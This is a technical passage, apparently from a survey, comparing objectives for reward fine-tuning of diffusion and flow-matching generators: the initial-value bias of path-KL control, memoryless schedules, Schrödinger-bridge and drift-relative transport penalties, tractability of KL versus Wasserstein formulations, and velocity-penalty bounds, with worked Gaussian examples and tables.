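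In an idealised example of the bias, half of all noise draws are type A, from which the base model produces a cat or a dog with equal probability. The other half are type B, from which it always produces a fox. Cats and foxes have reward 1, dogs have reward 0, and λ = log 3.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reward tilt | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Optimal control | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

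The reward tilt keeps the base model's ratio of two foxes for every cat, because foxes and cats have equal rewards. The control can turn dogs into cats, but it cannot make type B noise more common, so the share of foxes stays at 50%. The last row is therefore not a reward tilt for any λ, because its ratio of cats to foxes differs from the base model's.

The bias is most severe when the sampler adds no noise after the initial draw. The initial noise x_0 then determines the image x_1, so h_0(x_0) equals exp(λr(x_1)) and cancels the tilt completely. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues conclude that this form of fine-tuning would have no effect on a deterministic sampler.

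Path KL also splits into two parts, which helps locate the disagreement. The first is the endpoint KL, and the second is the average divergence between the steered and base models' routes to each image, where a route includes its starting noise. The second part is zero only if the steered model reaches every image by the base model's routes. But if cat images usually come from certain noise draws, making cats more common along the same routes would make those draws more common too. That is impossible when the noise distribution is fixed, so the control has to reach some cats by routes that are unusual for the base model, which makes the second part positive.

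### The size of the bias in a Gaussian example

We can calculate the toy case exactly using standard formulas for Gaussians, so the numbers below don't come from a paper. Let the initial noise and the sample both have distribution N(0,1), with correlation c under the base model, and let r(x) = x.

Given x_0, the base sample has distribution N(cx_0, 1 − c²). Therefore

V_0(x_0) = λcx_0 + ½λ²(1 − c²).

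Tilting a Gaussian by exp(λx) moves its mean by λ times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. The steered sample from each x_0 therefore has mean cx_0 + λ(1 − c²). Averaging over the noise gives the output N(λ(1 − c²), 1), so the mean shifts by λ(1 − c²) instead of λ.

The path KL is λ times the average reward minus the average value, or λ²(1 − c²)/2. The endpoint KL between the steered and base outputs is half the squared shift, or λ²(1 − c²)²/2. With constant noise strength σ, the toy model has c = exp(−πσ²/4), so different values of c correspond to different samplers. For λ = 2:

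| Sampler | c | Mean of output | Path KL | Endpoint KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE, no noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant noise, σ ≈ 0.94 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Constant noise, σ = 2 | 0.04 | 1.996 | 1.996 | 1.993 |
| Noise and sample independent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At c = 0.5, the shift is a quarter smaller than intended, and the path KL is a third larger than the endpoint KL. In this example the output is still a reward tilt, but with λ = 1.5. Raising λ to 2.67 would restore the mean of 2, with a path KL of 2.67. The fox example shows that retuning λ does not always correct the bias.

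Stronger noise makes a sample's end point independent of its starting point, and in the toy case σ = 2 is enough to make the bias negligible. The toy case doesn't show how much noise a large image model would need. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues plot a one-dimensional flow-matching model in which constant noise leaves the fine-tuned distribution visibly different from the tilted distribution.

### Removing the link between noise and sample

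If X_0 and X_1 are independent under the base process, h_0(x_0) equals Z for every x_0, so the extra factor is constant and the control produces exactly the reward tilt. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that the control problem does not lead to the tilt unless the initial noise and the sample are independent.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues obtain this independence by choosing the noise strength during fine-tuning. Take the linear interpolant and run time backwards from the image at t = 1. To match the interpolant, the image's coefficient has to fall as t, which happens if the position shrinks at rate 1/t. The accumulated noise has to have variance (1 − t)². Only one noise strength keeps the variance on that schedule:

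σ_t² = 2(1 − t)/t.

At t = 0, the image's coefficient is exactly zero, leaving only noise that is independent of the image. The reverse SDE with the same σ_t has the same distribution over paths, so its starting noise is also independent of the image it generates, which makes the schedule memoryless.

The memoryless schedule's noise is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. σ_t is about 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 at t = ½, and 0.47 at t = 0.9. The heavy early noise scrambles the starting point before there is an image to damage. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulating this process takes many steps and is numerically unstable for flow-matching models. DDPM, the standard stochastic sampler for diffusion models, is already memoryless in the limit of small steps, but the deterministic samplers that most developers use are not.

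Other schedules are memoryless too. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove an exact condition for this, and any schedule with more noise than 2(1 − t)/t satisfies it. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes the standard choice as sufficient for reaching the tilted distribution, and derives a training loss for general schedules. However, the output formula above implies that the optimal control under a schedule with memory will usually not produce the tilted distribution.

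Unlike other choices, the standard schedule lets engineers change samplers afterwards. Under this schedule, the base model's intermediate state on the way to an image x_1 has the distribution used in training, which is tx_1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 − t. Bergmeister and colleagues prove that the optimal control preserves this distribution for each image and changes only how often each image appears. The steered process therefore reverses ordinary noising applied to images drawn from the reward-tilted distribution. It has the same score and velocity as a model pretrained from scratch on those images.

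At time t, the steered density is ρ_t(x)h_t(x)/Z, so the new score is

∇log ρ_t(x) + ∇V_t(x).

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, build on this relation to describe many fine-tuning methods as regression toward a shifted score. The usual formula connecting score and velocity still applies, and it gives the steered ODE

dX_t/dt = v_t(X_t) + [(1 − t)/t] ∇V_t(X_t).

A developer can thus fine-tune with heavy noise and then sample with none. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the standard memoryless schedule allows sampling at any noise level after fine-tuning. With other memoryless schedules, the finished samples still follow the tilted distribution, but the intermediate states don't match noised versions of it, so the formula connecting score and velocity doesn't hold.

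In the toy case, the memoryless control is

u_t = λ√(2t(1 − t)) / [(1 − t)² + t²].

The control u_t is the same for every x, is zero at both ends and peaks at 1.41λ halfway through. Most of it is applied in the middle of the run, when the sample has begun to take shape but noise can still move it easily. Half the integral of u_t² is λ²/2, which matches the endpoint KL. After conversion to the ODE, the mean moves steadily from 0 to λ, and a noise draw x_0 ends at x_0 + λ.

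These results assume a perfectly trained base model, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues state. If the score is inexact, the noisy sampler and the ODE produce somewhat different outputs even before steering. Fine-tuning then anchors the model to the noisy sampler's output, although users see the ODE's output.

### Changing the initial noise

Uehara and colleagues take another route, which is to let the distribution of the initial noise change along with the control. If the new noise distribution is ν, the path KL gains the term KL(ν‖ρ_0). (Their printed objective halves this term; Tang's derivation gives it in full.) Once the best control is known, what remains is to maximise

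E_ν[V_0(X_0)] − KL(ν‖ρ_0).

This has the same form as the original endpoint problem, with V_0 in place of λr. Its solution is the density proportional to ρ_0(x_0)h_0(x_0), which makes promising noise more common. The factor h_0 cancels the 1/h_0 in the steered process, so the output is the reward tilt for any schedule with positive noise.

In the Gaussian example, the best starting distribution is N(λc, 1). The shifted start adds λc² to the final mean and the control adds λ(1 − c²), so the mean shifts by λ in total. With λ = 2 and c = 0.5, moving the starting mean to 1 contributes 0.5 to the KL divergence, and the control contributes 1.5. The total of 2 equals the endpoint KL, which is the minimum for this shift.

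The new noise distribution, which may have several separate peaks, is hard to sample from in practice. Uehara and colleagues therefore run a second diffusion before the first. It starts at a single fixed point and, without control, would produce ordinary Gaussian noise. They train a control for it using V_0 as the reward. This second diffusion has no initial-value bias of its own because every path begins at the same point.

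The method first needs an estimate of V_0, which one can get by running the base model from many noise draws, recording the rewards and fitting a network to exp(λr). The exponentials make this fit unstable when λ is large, so Uehara and colleagues recommend fitting the reward itself. This gives V_0 up to scale and a constant if the random part of the reward has the same distribution for every noise draw. That condition holds in the Gaussian example but may not hold for images. Tang bounds the error of the final output by the sum of one term for errors in the control and another for errors in the starting distribution, so a poor estimate of V_0 can offset what the method gains.

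Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this approach only moves the difficulty to tilting the noise, which requires an auxiliary model. The extra diffusion must also run for every generated sample. The memoryless schedule needs no second model and adds its heavy noise only during fine-tuning, so it is the simpler choice when the numerical problems near t = 0 are manageable. Learning the noise distribution remains useful when the base sampler's schedule can't be changed.

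### The endpoint penalty behind path KL

With the noise distribution held at ρ_0, the control problem is also an endpoint problem, but with a penalty other than KL. For any output distribution ν, define the *Schrödinger-bridge cost*

SB(ρ_0, ν) = the smallest path KL from the base process among all processes that start from ρ_0 and end at ν.

Mammadov and colleagues prove that maximising reward minus path KL has the same optimal value as maximising

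λE_ν[r] − SB(ρ_0, ν)

over output distributions ν. The reward depends only on where paths end. One can therefore fix the output distribution, find the cheapest process that reaches it, and then choose the best output distribution. An optimal steered process is a Schrödinger bridge between the noise and its own output, with the base model as the reference.

On this view, the initial-value bias comes from the choice of objective, not from an error in solving the control problem. The control maximises the objective exactly, but the objective measures closeness by the Schrödinger-bridge cost, whereas the reward tilt measures it by endpoint KL. Whether the difference is a defect depends on which measure the developer wanted.

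Endpoint KL lets probability move between any images that the base model produces. If the process can follow the base model's paths between the endpoints, the Schrödinger-bridge penalty SB(ρ_0, ν) is the smallest KL divergence from the base model's joint distribution of noise and image to a coupling of ρ_0 and ν. Each noise draw must therefore keep its share of the probability, which can move only among the images reachable from that draw.

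In the fox example, the reward tilt has an endpoint KL of only 0.07 from the base model. Its Schrödinger-bridge cost is infinite because no control can produce 60% foxes when only half of the noise leads to them. In the Gaussian example, the target N(m,1) has an endpoint KL of m²/2 and a Schrödinger-bridge cost of m²/[2(1 − c²)]. The Schrödinger-bridge cost is never smaller than the endpoint KL, and it grows without limit as the noise gets closer to fully determining the sample.

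Under a memoryless schedule, the base model produces images with the same probabilities from every noise draw, so the restriction has no effect and the Schrödinger-bridge cost equals the endpoint KL. At the other extreme, as the sampler's noise goes to zero, the cost multiplied by the squared noise strength approaches a transport cost measured relative to the base drift.

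## What changes when closeness is measured by transport?

A transport penalty grows with the distance samples move, so the optimal solution moves each sample part of the way toward higher reward. With a KL penalty, the optimal solution instead makes high-reward samples more common. Which problem is easier to solve depends on the reward.

### One decision per sample

Take half the squared Wasserstein distance as the penalty. The problem is then to choose the output distribution q that maximises

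λE_q[r] − ½W2²(q, ρ_1).

W2² is a minimum over couplings, so we can choose q and its coupling with ρ_1 together. The coupling pairs each base sample x with a destination y, and the objective is the average over these pairs of

λr(y) − ½‖y − x‖².

The only constraint is that x has distribution ρ_1. In ordinary optimal transport the destinations must also add up to a prescribed target, so sending one sample somewhere limits where the others can go. Here the target is free, and each x can go wherever is best for it alone:

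T(x) = the y that maximises λr(y) − ½‖y − x‖².

This T is the *proximal map* of the reward. Moitra and colleagues prove that, when samples lie in a bounded region, applying T to every base sample gives an optimal output distribution. If several destinations tie for the maximum, T can map the sample to any of them.

For a smooth reward, setting the derivative to zero gives

T(x) = x + λ∇r(T(x)).

Each sample moves uphill on the reward, with the step set by the slope at its destination instead of its starting point. In the toy case, with base N(0,1) and r(x) = x, the slope is 1 everywhere, so every sample moves by λ and the output is N(λ,1). The reward tilt also gives N(λ,1), but the two agree only because the reward is linear and the base has variance 1.

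### A base distribution with two humps

Moitra and colleagues illustrate the difference with a base distribution that has two equal humps, ½N(−2, 0.7²) + ½N(2, 0.7²), and the reward r(x) = −0.15(x − 2)². The reward is highest at 2, the center of the right hump. They use λ = 1 for the KL penalty and, in the convention above, λ = 10/3 for the transport penalty.

The tilt multiplies the base density by exp(r). This cuts the left hump from 50% of the mass to 11% and shifts its centre from −2 to −1.49, because the reward favours the hump's right-hand side. The proximal map, T(x) = 1 + x/2, moves the left hump's centre from −2 to 0 and leaves the right hump centred at 2. Each hump keeps half the mass.

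The figures below come from Gaussian formulas and a numerical calculation, not from the paper.

| Distribution | Left hump | Average reward | KL from base | Squared W2 from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50%, centred at −2 | −1.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward tilt | 11%, centred at −1.49 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| Proximal map | 50%, centred at 0 | −0.32 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The two steered distributions have similar average rewards, but the tilt is closer to the base in KL and the proximal map's output is closer in W2. The tilt moves 39% of the mass from one hump to the other, which is a long way in W2. The proximal map puts half of its samples around 0, where the base density is only about 3% of its peak, so its KL divergence from the base is large. If the humps were dogs and cats and the reward favoured cats, the tilt would produce more cats, while the proximal map would turn every dog into something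 halfway to a cat. Such in-between samples look like data only if some of the data lie near them.

The proximal map also halves the width of both humps, while the tilt only narrows them from 0.7 to 0.65. For a concave reward (one that curves downward everywhere, like this one), a proximal map never moves two samples further apart. A transport penalty can therefore preserve the share of each kind of sample but still reduce variety by making samples of the same kind more alike.

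### A transport cost built from the base drift

Mammadov and colleagues point out a practical drawback of the penalty ½W2²(q, ρ_1). Its solution is a map T applied to finished samples, so the steered generator has two stages. The base model produces x, and T then moves it to T(x). Measuring the distance from the noise distribution ρ_0 instead would avoid the second stage, but ½W2²(q, ρ_0) does not depend on the base model.

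Their alternative starts from the noise and charges only for departures from the base model's own motion. Let v_t be the velocity of the base ODE. For a noise draw x and an output y, define

c(x, y) = the minimum of ∫₀¹ ½‖dω_t/dt − v_t(ω_t)‖² dt over all paths ω from x to y.

The cost c(x, y) is zero when y is the output the base model would have produced from x. The *drift-relative transport cost* of an output distribution q is the smallest average of c(x, y) over couplings of ρ_0 and q. If the base velocity were zero everywhere, this transport cost would reduce to ½W2²(q, ρ_0).

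The idea comes from control engineering. Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2014), in *On the relation between optimal transport and Schrödinger bridges*, posed it as optimal transport with a prior, where the prior is an existing flow that needs adjusting to reach new end distributions. Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2015), in *Optimal transport over a linear dynamical system*, described the same problem as steering particles through an ambient current that may help or hinder the transport. Their intended applications were drone swarms and particle beams.

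The argument that gave the proximal map still works with c in place of squared distance. Mammadov and colleagues prove that each noise draw x should go to the y that maximises

λr(y) − c(x, y).

The conditions are mild. The base velocity must be reasonably smooth and grow at most linearly, the reward must have an upper bound, and the distributions must have finite variance. The linear reward in the toy case has no upper bound, but the transport problem still has a solution because the quadratic cost eventually outweighs the reward. With the reward x², neither the transport problem nor the tilt has a solution once λ is large enough.

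### The same problem as deterministic control

Nobody needs to search over destinations one noise draw at a time. The problem is equivalent to choosing a control u that maximises

E[λr(X_1) − ½ ∫₀¹ ‖u_t(X_t)‖² dt], where dX_t/dt = v_t(X_t) + u_t(X_t).

Any control sends each noise draw x along some path to some output y. The energy of that path is at least c(x, y), so no control can do better than the per-sample rule. A control that takes every x along the lowest-energy path to its best destination achieves the same value, provided a single velocity field can generate all these paths. To show that one can, Mammadov and colleagues use Chen, Georgiou and Pavon's version of Benamou and Brenier's formula, which includes a prior flow. The steered model is then a single ODE with velocity v_t + u_t, and no second stage is needed.

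An exactly optimal control may not exist. Suppose two equally good destinations lie on either side of a noise draw. Draws slightly to either side of it should go to the destination on that side, which splits the distribution at that point. A smooth velocity field cannot create this split, but it can come as close to the optimum as we like by stretching a small gap into a wide one.

As in the problem with noise, the optimal control is the gradient of the value function, u_t = ∇V_t. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation loses the term that came from the noise:

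∂_tV_t + v_t·∇V_t + ½‖∇V_t‖² = 0, with V_1 = λr.

Without noise, V_t is no longer the logarithm of an average over the base model's continuations. The base ODE has only one continuation from each point, so that formula would give λ times the reward of the unsteered output, leaving out both the extra reward still available from steering and the penalty for steering. Fine-tuning therefore has to estimate the gradient of V_t another way.

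### How far the toy distribution moves

In the toy case, the base ODE keeps each point's position proportional to σ_t = √((1 − t)² + t²), so a push at time t reaches the end multiplied by 1/σ_t. The general formula that Chen and colleagues give for linear drifts says that the least energy needed for a displacement y − x is ½(y − x)² divided by the integral of the squared multipliers. Here the integral is

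∫₀¹ dt / [(1 − t)² + t²] = π/2,

so c(x, y) = (y − x)²/π. Maximising λy − (y − x)²/π gives y = x + πλ/2. The mean moves by about 1.57λ, compared with λ under both the KL penalty and ½W2². The control is u_t = λ/σ_t, which is λ at both ends and 1.41λ halfway through, when the coming expansion will magnify a push the most. Like the current in the engineering example, the base flow does part of the work.

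The comparison depends on the width of the base distribution. If the base is N(0, s²), the same formula gives c(x, y) = (y − sx)²/(πs), where sx is the base model's output from x. With r(x) = x and λ = 1, the mean moves as follows.

| Standard deviation s of the base | KL penalty | Drift-relative cost | ½W2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 1 |

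The shift is proportional to s² under KL and to s under the drift-relative cost, and doesn't depend on s under W2. KL strongly limits shifts in directions where the base distribution is narrow, while W2 limits them equally in all directions. For Gaussian data, the drift-relative cost falls between the two. This difference affects whether steered samples stay near the data manifold, because the narrow directions there lead away from the data.

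These drift-relative figures also depend on the base model's path from noise to samples, even when the outputs are the same. A generator with zero velocity everywhere maps each noise draw to the same sample as the toy flow, so it too turns N(0,1) into N(0,1). But its drift-relative cost is ½(y − x)², so the same reward would move its mean by λ instead of 1.57λ.

### The limit of vanishing noise

The drift-relative cost is also what remains of the Schrödinger-bridge cost when the sampler's noise goes to zero. Suppose the noise has constant strength √ε. An extra drift w then adds ‖w‖²/(2ε) to the path KL per unit of time, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Multiplying by ε leaves the control energy ½‖w‖², which stays finite. Mammadov and colleagues state the result as

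ε × (Schrödinger-bridge cost from ρ_0 to q) → drift-relative cost of q, as ε → 0.

The toy case confirms this for the target N(m,1), where the bridge cost was m²/[2(1 − c²)]. Here c, the correlation between noise and sample, is exp(−πε/4). Multiplied by ε, the cost is 0.63m² for ε = 1, 0.34m² for ε = 0.1 and 0.32m² for ε = 0.01. As ε goes to 0, it approaches m²/π, or about 0.318m², which equals the drift-relative cost of moving the mean by m.

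The factor ε is why a deterministic sampler can respond to steering. With λ fixed, the path-KL control moves the toy mean by λ(1 − exp(−πε/2)), which goes to zero as the noise does. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues concluded from this effect that such fine-tuning would leave a deterministic sampler unchanged. If the reward scale grows as λ/ε instead, the shift tends to πλ/2. In this limit, the reward becomes ever stronger relative to the path KL, so there is no reason to expect the limit to produce the reward tilt.

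The limit is better established for some base drifts than for others. Chen and colleagues prove it for linear drifts in their 2015 paper and show that the transport problem has a unique solution in that case. Their 2014 paper presents the limit for any reference process whose future depends only on its current state, and works out the Gaussian case. For the nonlinear drift of a neural network, Mammadov and colleagues name the tools needed and cite this earlier work for the main steps of the proof.

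### What each penalty leaves unchanged

A tilt multiplies the densities of equally rewarded samples by the same factor, so for any λ it preserves the base model's proportions within each *level set* of the reward (a set of samples with the same reward). Mammadov and colleagues stress that transport does not have this constraint, so it can reach output distributions that no tilt by the same reward can produce.

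In the two-hump example, the points 0 and 4 are equally far from 2 and so have equal rewards. The base density at 0 is twice the density at 4, and every tilt keeps that ratio. After the proximal map, the density at 0 is about 12 million times the density at 4.

Mammadov and colleagues present this freedom as a strength of transport, but the tilt can also reach distributions that the transport penalty cannot. With the quadratic reward of that example, the proximal map is a constant plus a multiple of x for every λ, so each hump always keeps half the mass, and no λ produces the tilt's split of 11% and 89%.

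A developer might want the tilt's constraint because it protects whatever the reward doesn't measure. If a reward scores only sharpness, the tilt doesn't change the mix of subjects among equally sharp images. Under a W2 penalty, the protection applies to the coordinates of each sample. If the reward depends on only some of them, the others don't change, because moving them would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

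These guarantees differ, as an example with two numbers shows. Suppose each number is standard normal in the base distribution, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and the reward is the first number. With λ = 1, the tilt raises the mean of the first number by 1 and the mean of the second by 0.8. It preserves the distribution of the second number given the first, so among outputs whose first number is 2, the second still averages 1.6. The proximal map adds 1 to the first number and leaves the second alone. The second number's overall distribution is therefore unchanged, but among outputs whose first number is 2, the second now averages only 0.8.

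### Does transport really earn more reward?

To compare the objectives without any training error, Mammadov and colleagues computed both optimal distributions for the base N(0,1) and a reward shaped like a bump of height 1 centred at K:

r(x) = exp(−(x − K)² / (2 × 2.25²)).

They set λ = 7 for both the KL penalty and the drift-relative cost, and moved the bump steadily outward. The average rewards were as follows.

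| Centre of the bump, K | Base | Reward tilt | Drift-relative transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.878 | 0.946 |
| 3 | 0.435 | 0.763 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.569 | 0.768 |
| 4.75 | 0.142 | 0.367 | 0.617 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.297 | 0.553 |

Transport achieves a higher reward in every row, and its lead grows from 0.068 to 0.256. Mammadov and colleagues conclude that transport helps most when the base model rarely produces high-reward samples, because a tilt can only reweight the probability mass already in the base distribution.

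The numbers are right, but the comparison uses the same λ for both methods even though their penalties are in different units. For the base N(0,1), Talagrand's inequality implies that ½W2² is never larger than the KL divergence. The drift-relative cost in this example is W2²/π, so it is at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the KL divergence for any output distribution. At equal λ, the transport penalty is always smaller, so the same λ produces stronger steering.

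Comparing the two methods at the same λ can be misleading. With a linear reward, drift-relative transport moves the mean by 1.57λ and the tilt moves it by λ, so transport gets 57% more reward. But raising the tilt's λ by 57% produces exactly the same distribution as transport.

For the bump at K = 5, the tilt matches transport's average reward of 0.553 numerically when λ rises from 7 to about 11.2, which raises its KL divergence from the base from 0.79 to about 3.1. By definition, the tilt has the smallest KL of any distribution with the same average reward, so the transported distribution's KL must also be at least about 3.1. In the original comparison, transport therefore had nearly twice the tilt's reward but at least about four times its KL. At equal reward, measuring distance by transport cost instead of KL reverses the ranking, because the transported distribution has the smallest transport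 cost for its reward.

A tilt can only reweight existing mass, but this is an absolute limit only where the base model has zero density. N(0,1) has positive density everywhere, so a tilt with large enough λ can bring the reward as close to 1 as we like. Where the base density is zero, transport can reach high-reward samples that no tilt can. Whether this is desirable depends on the reward, since a learned reward is least reliable on samples unlike its training data.

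The bump also shows that transport does not help every sample equally. With K = 5 and λ = 7, a noise draw at −0.5 ends at about 2.4, where the reward is 0.51. A draw at −1 ends at only −0.25, with a reward of 0.07, because the slope of the bump is too shallow there for the extra reward to outweigh the penalty for moving farther. Steering leaves these two samples more than 2.5 units apart, compared with 0.5 under the base model.

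### Which problem is easier to solve

A reward that makes it easy to sample from a tilt can make it hard to find the best destination for a sample, and vice versa. Moitra and colleagues compare the KL and W2² penalties for an idealised base model whose samples lie in a bounded region and whose exact score is available at every noise level.

Transport can be easier to compute than the tilt when the reward r is concave, because λr(y) − ½‖y − x‖² is then concave in y and has a single peak, which standard convex optimisation finds efficiently. Moitra and colleagues proved in an earlier paper that the tilt can be intractable even when the reward is a negative quadratic that depends on only one direction, such as r(x) = −(a·x)² for a fixed vector a. An efficient algorithm for all such cases, even an approximate one, would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer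 scientists consider very unlikely.

The following example, which is not the hardness proof itself, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the base model produces a list x of random signs, each +1 or −1, and let a be a list of whole numbers. The reward −(a·x)² is highest when the signs divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums. If such a division exists, a strong tilt produces one almost every time, but finding one is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. The proximal map has a simple formula, which moves x along the direction a until a·x is close to zero. Transport is easier here because it can produce outputs that the base model never could, with entries other than +1 and −1, and these outputs don't solve the partition problem.

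Convex rewards, which curve upward, are tractable under KL if they depend on only a few directions. Write the reward as r(x) = f(Ax), where A reduces a sample to k numbers and f is convex with slope at most L. The algorithm relies on the fact that a diffusion model can be tilted efficiently by any linear reward. It has four steps:

1. Cover the possible values of Ax with a grid, and take the tangent plane to f at each grid point.
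2. Combine the planes into a smooth function G that lies slightly above f and whose exponential is a sum of exponentials of linear functions. The tilt by G is then a mixture of linear tilts.
3. Draw a sample from that mixture.
4. Keep it with probability exp(f − G), which corrects for the gap between the two functions, and otherwise draw again.

The number of planes is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, where R bounds the size of Ax. For LR = 5, the bound is 21 planes for one direction, 9,261 for three and about 17 trillion for ten. The reward scale λ multiplies L, so stronger steering also needs more planes.

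With a W2 penalty, the problem can be solved when the reward depends on only a few directions, whether or not f is convex, because the search covers only the k numbers that determine the reward and the best values of the other coordinates follow directly. With many directions, convex rewards can be intractable for transport too. Moitra and colleagues show this with a base model that always outputs zero and a convex quadratic reward whose highest points within a box solve the NP-hard maximum-cut problem on a graph. Their proof uses an upper limit on W2 instead of the penalty.

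| Reward | KL penalty | W2² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | Can be intractable, even for one direction | Tractable |
| Convex, few directions | Tractable | Tractable |
| Neither, few directions | Can be intractable | Tractable |
| Convex, many directions | Can be intractable | Can be intractable |

"Tractable" means somewhat different things in the two columns. For KL, the theorem guarantees samples from a distribution close to the tilt, but for transport with few directions, it guarantees only a nearly optimal objective value, which a very different distribution might also achieve. Moitra and colleagues also leave open what happens when the score has errors, as any trained model's score does.

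Rewards such as HPSv2 are not known to fall within the table's tractable cases. They are deep networks applied to whole images, and there is no reason to expect them to be concave or convex, or to depend on only a few directions. For them, gradient ascent on λr(y) − ½‖y − x‖² may stop at a local maximum. The results for W2² also do not automatically carry over to the drift-relative cost. With a linear base drift, c(x, y) is quadratic in y, and a concave reward still gives a single maximum. But the drift of an image model is nonlinear, so c(x, y) can have several local minima in y.

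## How is distortion from the pretrained model measured?

A developer can measure distortion in the distribution of finished samples, the distribution of whole sampling paths, or the velocity field the network computes. The velocity field and the noise schedule together determine the paths, and the paths determine the finished samples. Users see only the finished samples, but the distribution of those samples is the hardest of the three to compare because nobody can compute its density for images. Comparing two velocity fields at a point takes only two network evaluations, so most training methods penalise velocity differences and rely on a bound to limit the resulting differences in paths and finished samples.

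The measures can disagree even in the toy case with base N(0,1). Suppose fine-tuning replaces the toy flow's velocity with zero. Every noise draw still ends where it did before, so any measure on finished samples gives zero distortion, but the mean squared velocity difference along the new paths is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. Passaro and colleagues raise the same objection to velocity penalties in general, which discourage changes in the sampling dynamics even when the outputs stay the same.

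### When a velocity penalty equals path KL

Path KL is an upper bound on endpoint KL because it adds a non-negative term for the routes samples take. Endpoint KL gives no upper bound on path KL. The reward tilt in the fox example, for instance, has a small endpoint KL, but no control can reach it.

For a stochastic sampler, path KL is also a weighted velocity penalty. The sampler's drift contains the score, which the velocity determines through ∇log ρ_t(x) = [t v_t(x) − x]/(1 − t). If fine-tuning changes the network's velocity by Δv_t, the drift therefore changes by

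[1 + tσ_t²/(2(1 − t))] Δv_t.

By Girsanov's theorem, path KL is the average of the squared drift change divided by 2σ_t², so

path KL = E ∫₀¹ w_t ‖Δv_t(X_t)‖² dt, with w_t = [1 + tσ_t²/(2(1 − t))]² / (2σ_t²).

The average is over the steered paths. Under the standard memoryless schedule, σ_t² = 2(1 − t)/t, the weight simplifies to t/(1 − t). No other noise schedule gives a smaller weight at any time. As the noise goes to zero, the weight goes to infinity, so path KL is useless for an ODE.

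Training code often uses different weights. Passaro and colleagues build on Bergmeister and colleagues' method, whose loss is weighted by 2(1 − t) in the time convention used here.

| Time t | Path KL, memoryless schedule | Path KL, constant noise σ = 1 | Uniform penalty | Weight 2(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 15.1 | 1 | 0.2 |

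The last column is largest where path KL has its smallest weights. The same factor multiplies the reward part of the loss, so it doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty at any one time. But the penalty is no longer a path KL, and its value is a poor measure of the endpoint KL. These methods also compare velocities at finished samples mixed with fresh noise, instead of at the states the sampler visited. Passaro and colleagues give this as another reason why the correspondence is loose.

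### Velocity differences and W2 for an ODE

A velocity penalty still limits how far an ODE's outputs can move. Run both models from the same noise draw, and let X_t be the steered position and Y_t the base position. Their velocities differ because the two networks disagree at X_t, and because the base velocity at X_t differs from the base velocity at Y_t. Let L be the *Lipschitz constant* of the base velocity, the largest rate at which it changes with position. Then

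d/dt ‖X_t − Y_t‖ ≤ ‖Δv_t(X_t)‖ + L‖X_t − Y_t‖.

A gap that opens at time s can grow by a factor of at most e^{L(1−s)} before the end. Adding up these contributions, a step known as Grönwall's inequality, gives

‖X_1 − Y_1‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ e^{L(1−s)} ‖Δv_s(X_s)‖ ds.

Now square both sides, apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and average over noise draws. Running both models from the same noise is one coupling of their outputs, and W2 is the minimum over all couplings, so

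W2²(q, ρ_1) ≤ e^{2L} ∫₀¹ E‖Δv_s(X_s)‖² ds.

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) give this bound in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*. *Minimum-Excess-Work Guidance* (2025) uses the same inequality to compare guided and unguided ODEs.

The constant e^{2L} is about 7 for L = 1, 22,000 for L = 5 and 485 million for L = 10. *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (2023) lets the Lipschitz constant vary with time, so only its integral over time appears in the exponent. This matters because the constant often blows up near t = 0 or t = 1, for example when the data don't fill the whole space.

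For a Gaussian base N(0, s²) we can compare both constants with the smallest one that holds for every possible change of velocity.

| Standard deviation s of the base | e^{2L} | Time-varying version | Smallest valid constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 4 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | about 24,000 | 102 | 0.157 |
| 0.01 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | about 10,000 | 0.0157 |

For a narrow base, the flow squeezes points together and shrinks most of the gaps that a control opens. The Lipschitz constant doesn't capture this, because it measures how fast the velocity changes, not whether points approach or separate. Where a flow pushes points apart, as it does between two separate modes, the gaps grow. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which the exponential factor is unavoidable, and notes that Brownian noise prevents this growth in the error. Points still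 separate when noise is added, but the expansion also spreads out the noise, so the two output distributions still overlap and the KL between them stays below the path KL.

Fan and colleagues add the velocity difference to their training loss with a coefficient α and uniform weight over time. They can leave out the factor e^{2L} because L is fixed by the base model, so α can absorb it. They need a penalty because their method repeatedly trains the model on its own outputs, weighted by exp(τr). Without one, N rounds of training produce the reward tilt with λ = Nτ, which collapses further toward the highest-reward image as training continues.

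Their penalty is named after W2, but it does not yield the solution of the W2 problem. By their analysis, the steered density is the base density multiplied by exp(Nτr(x) − P(x)), where P(x) accumulates the velocity differences at noised versions of x. This reweights the base model's samples, whereas the proximal map that solves the W2 problem moves them. The W2 distances they plot are values of the upper bound, so the true distances may be much smaller.

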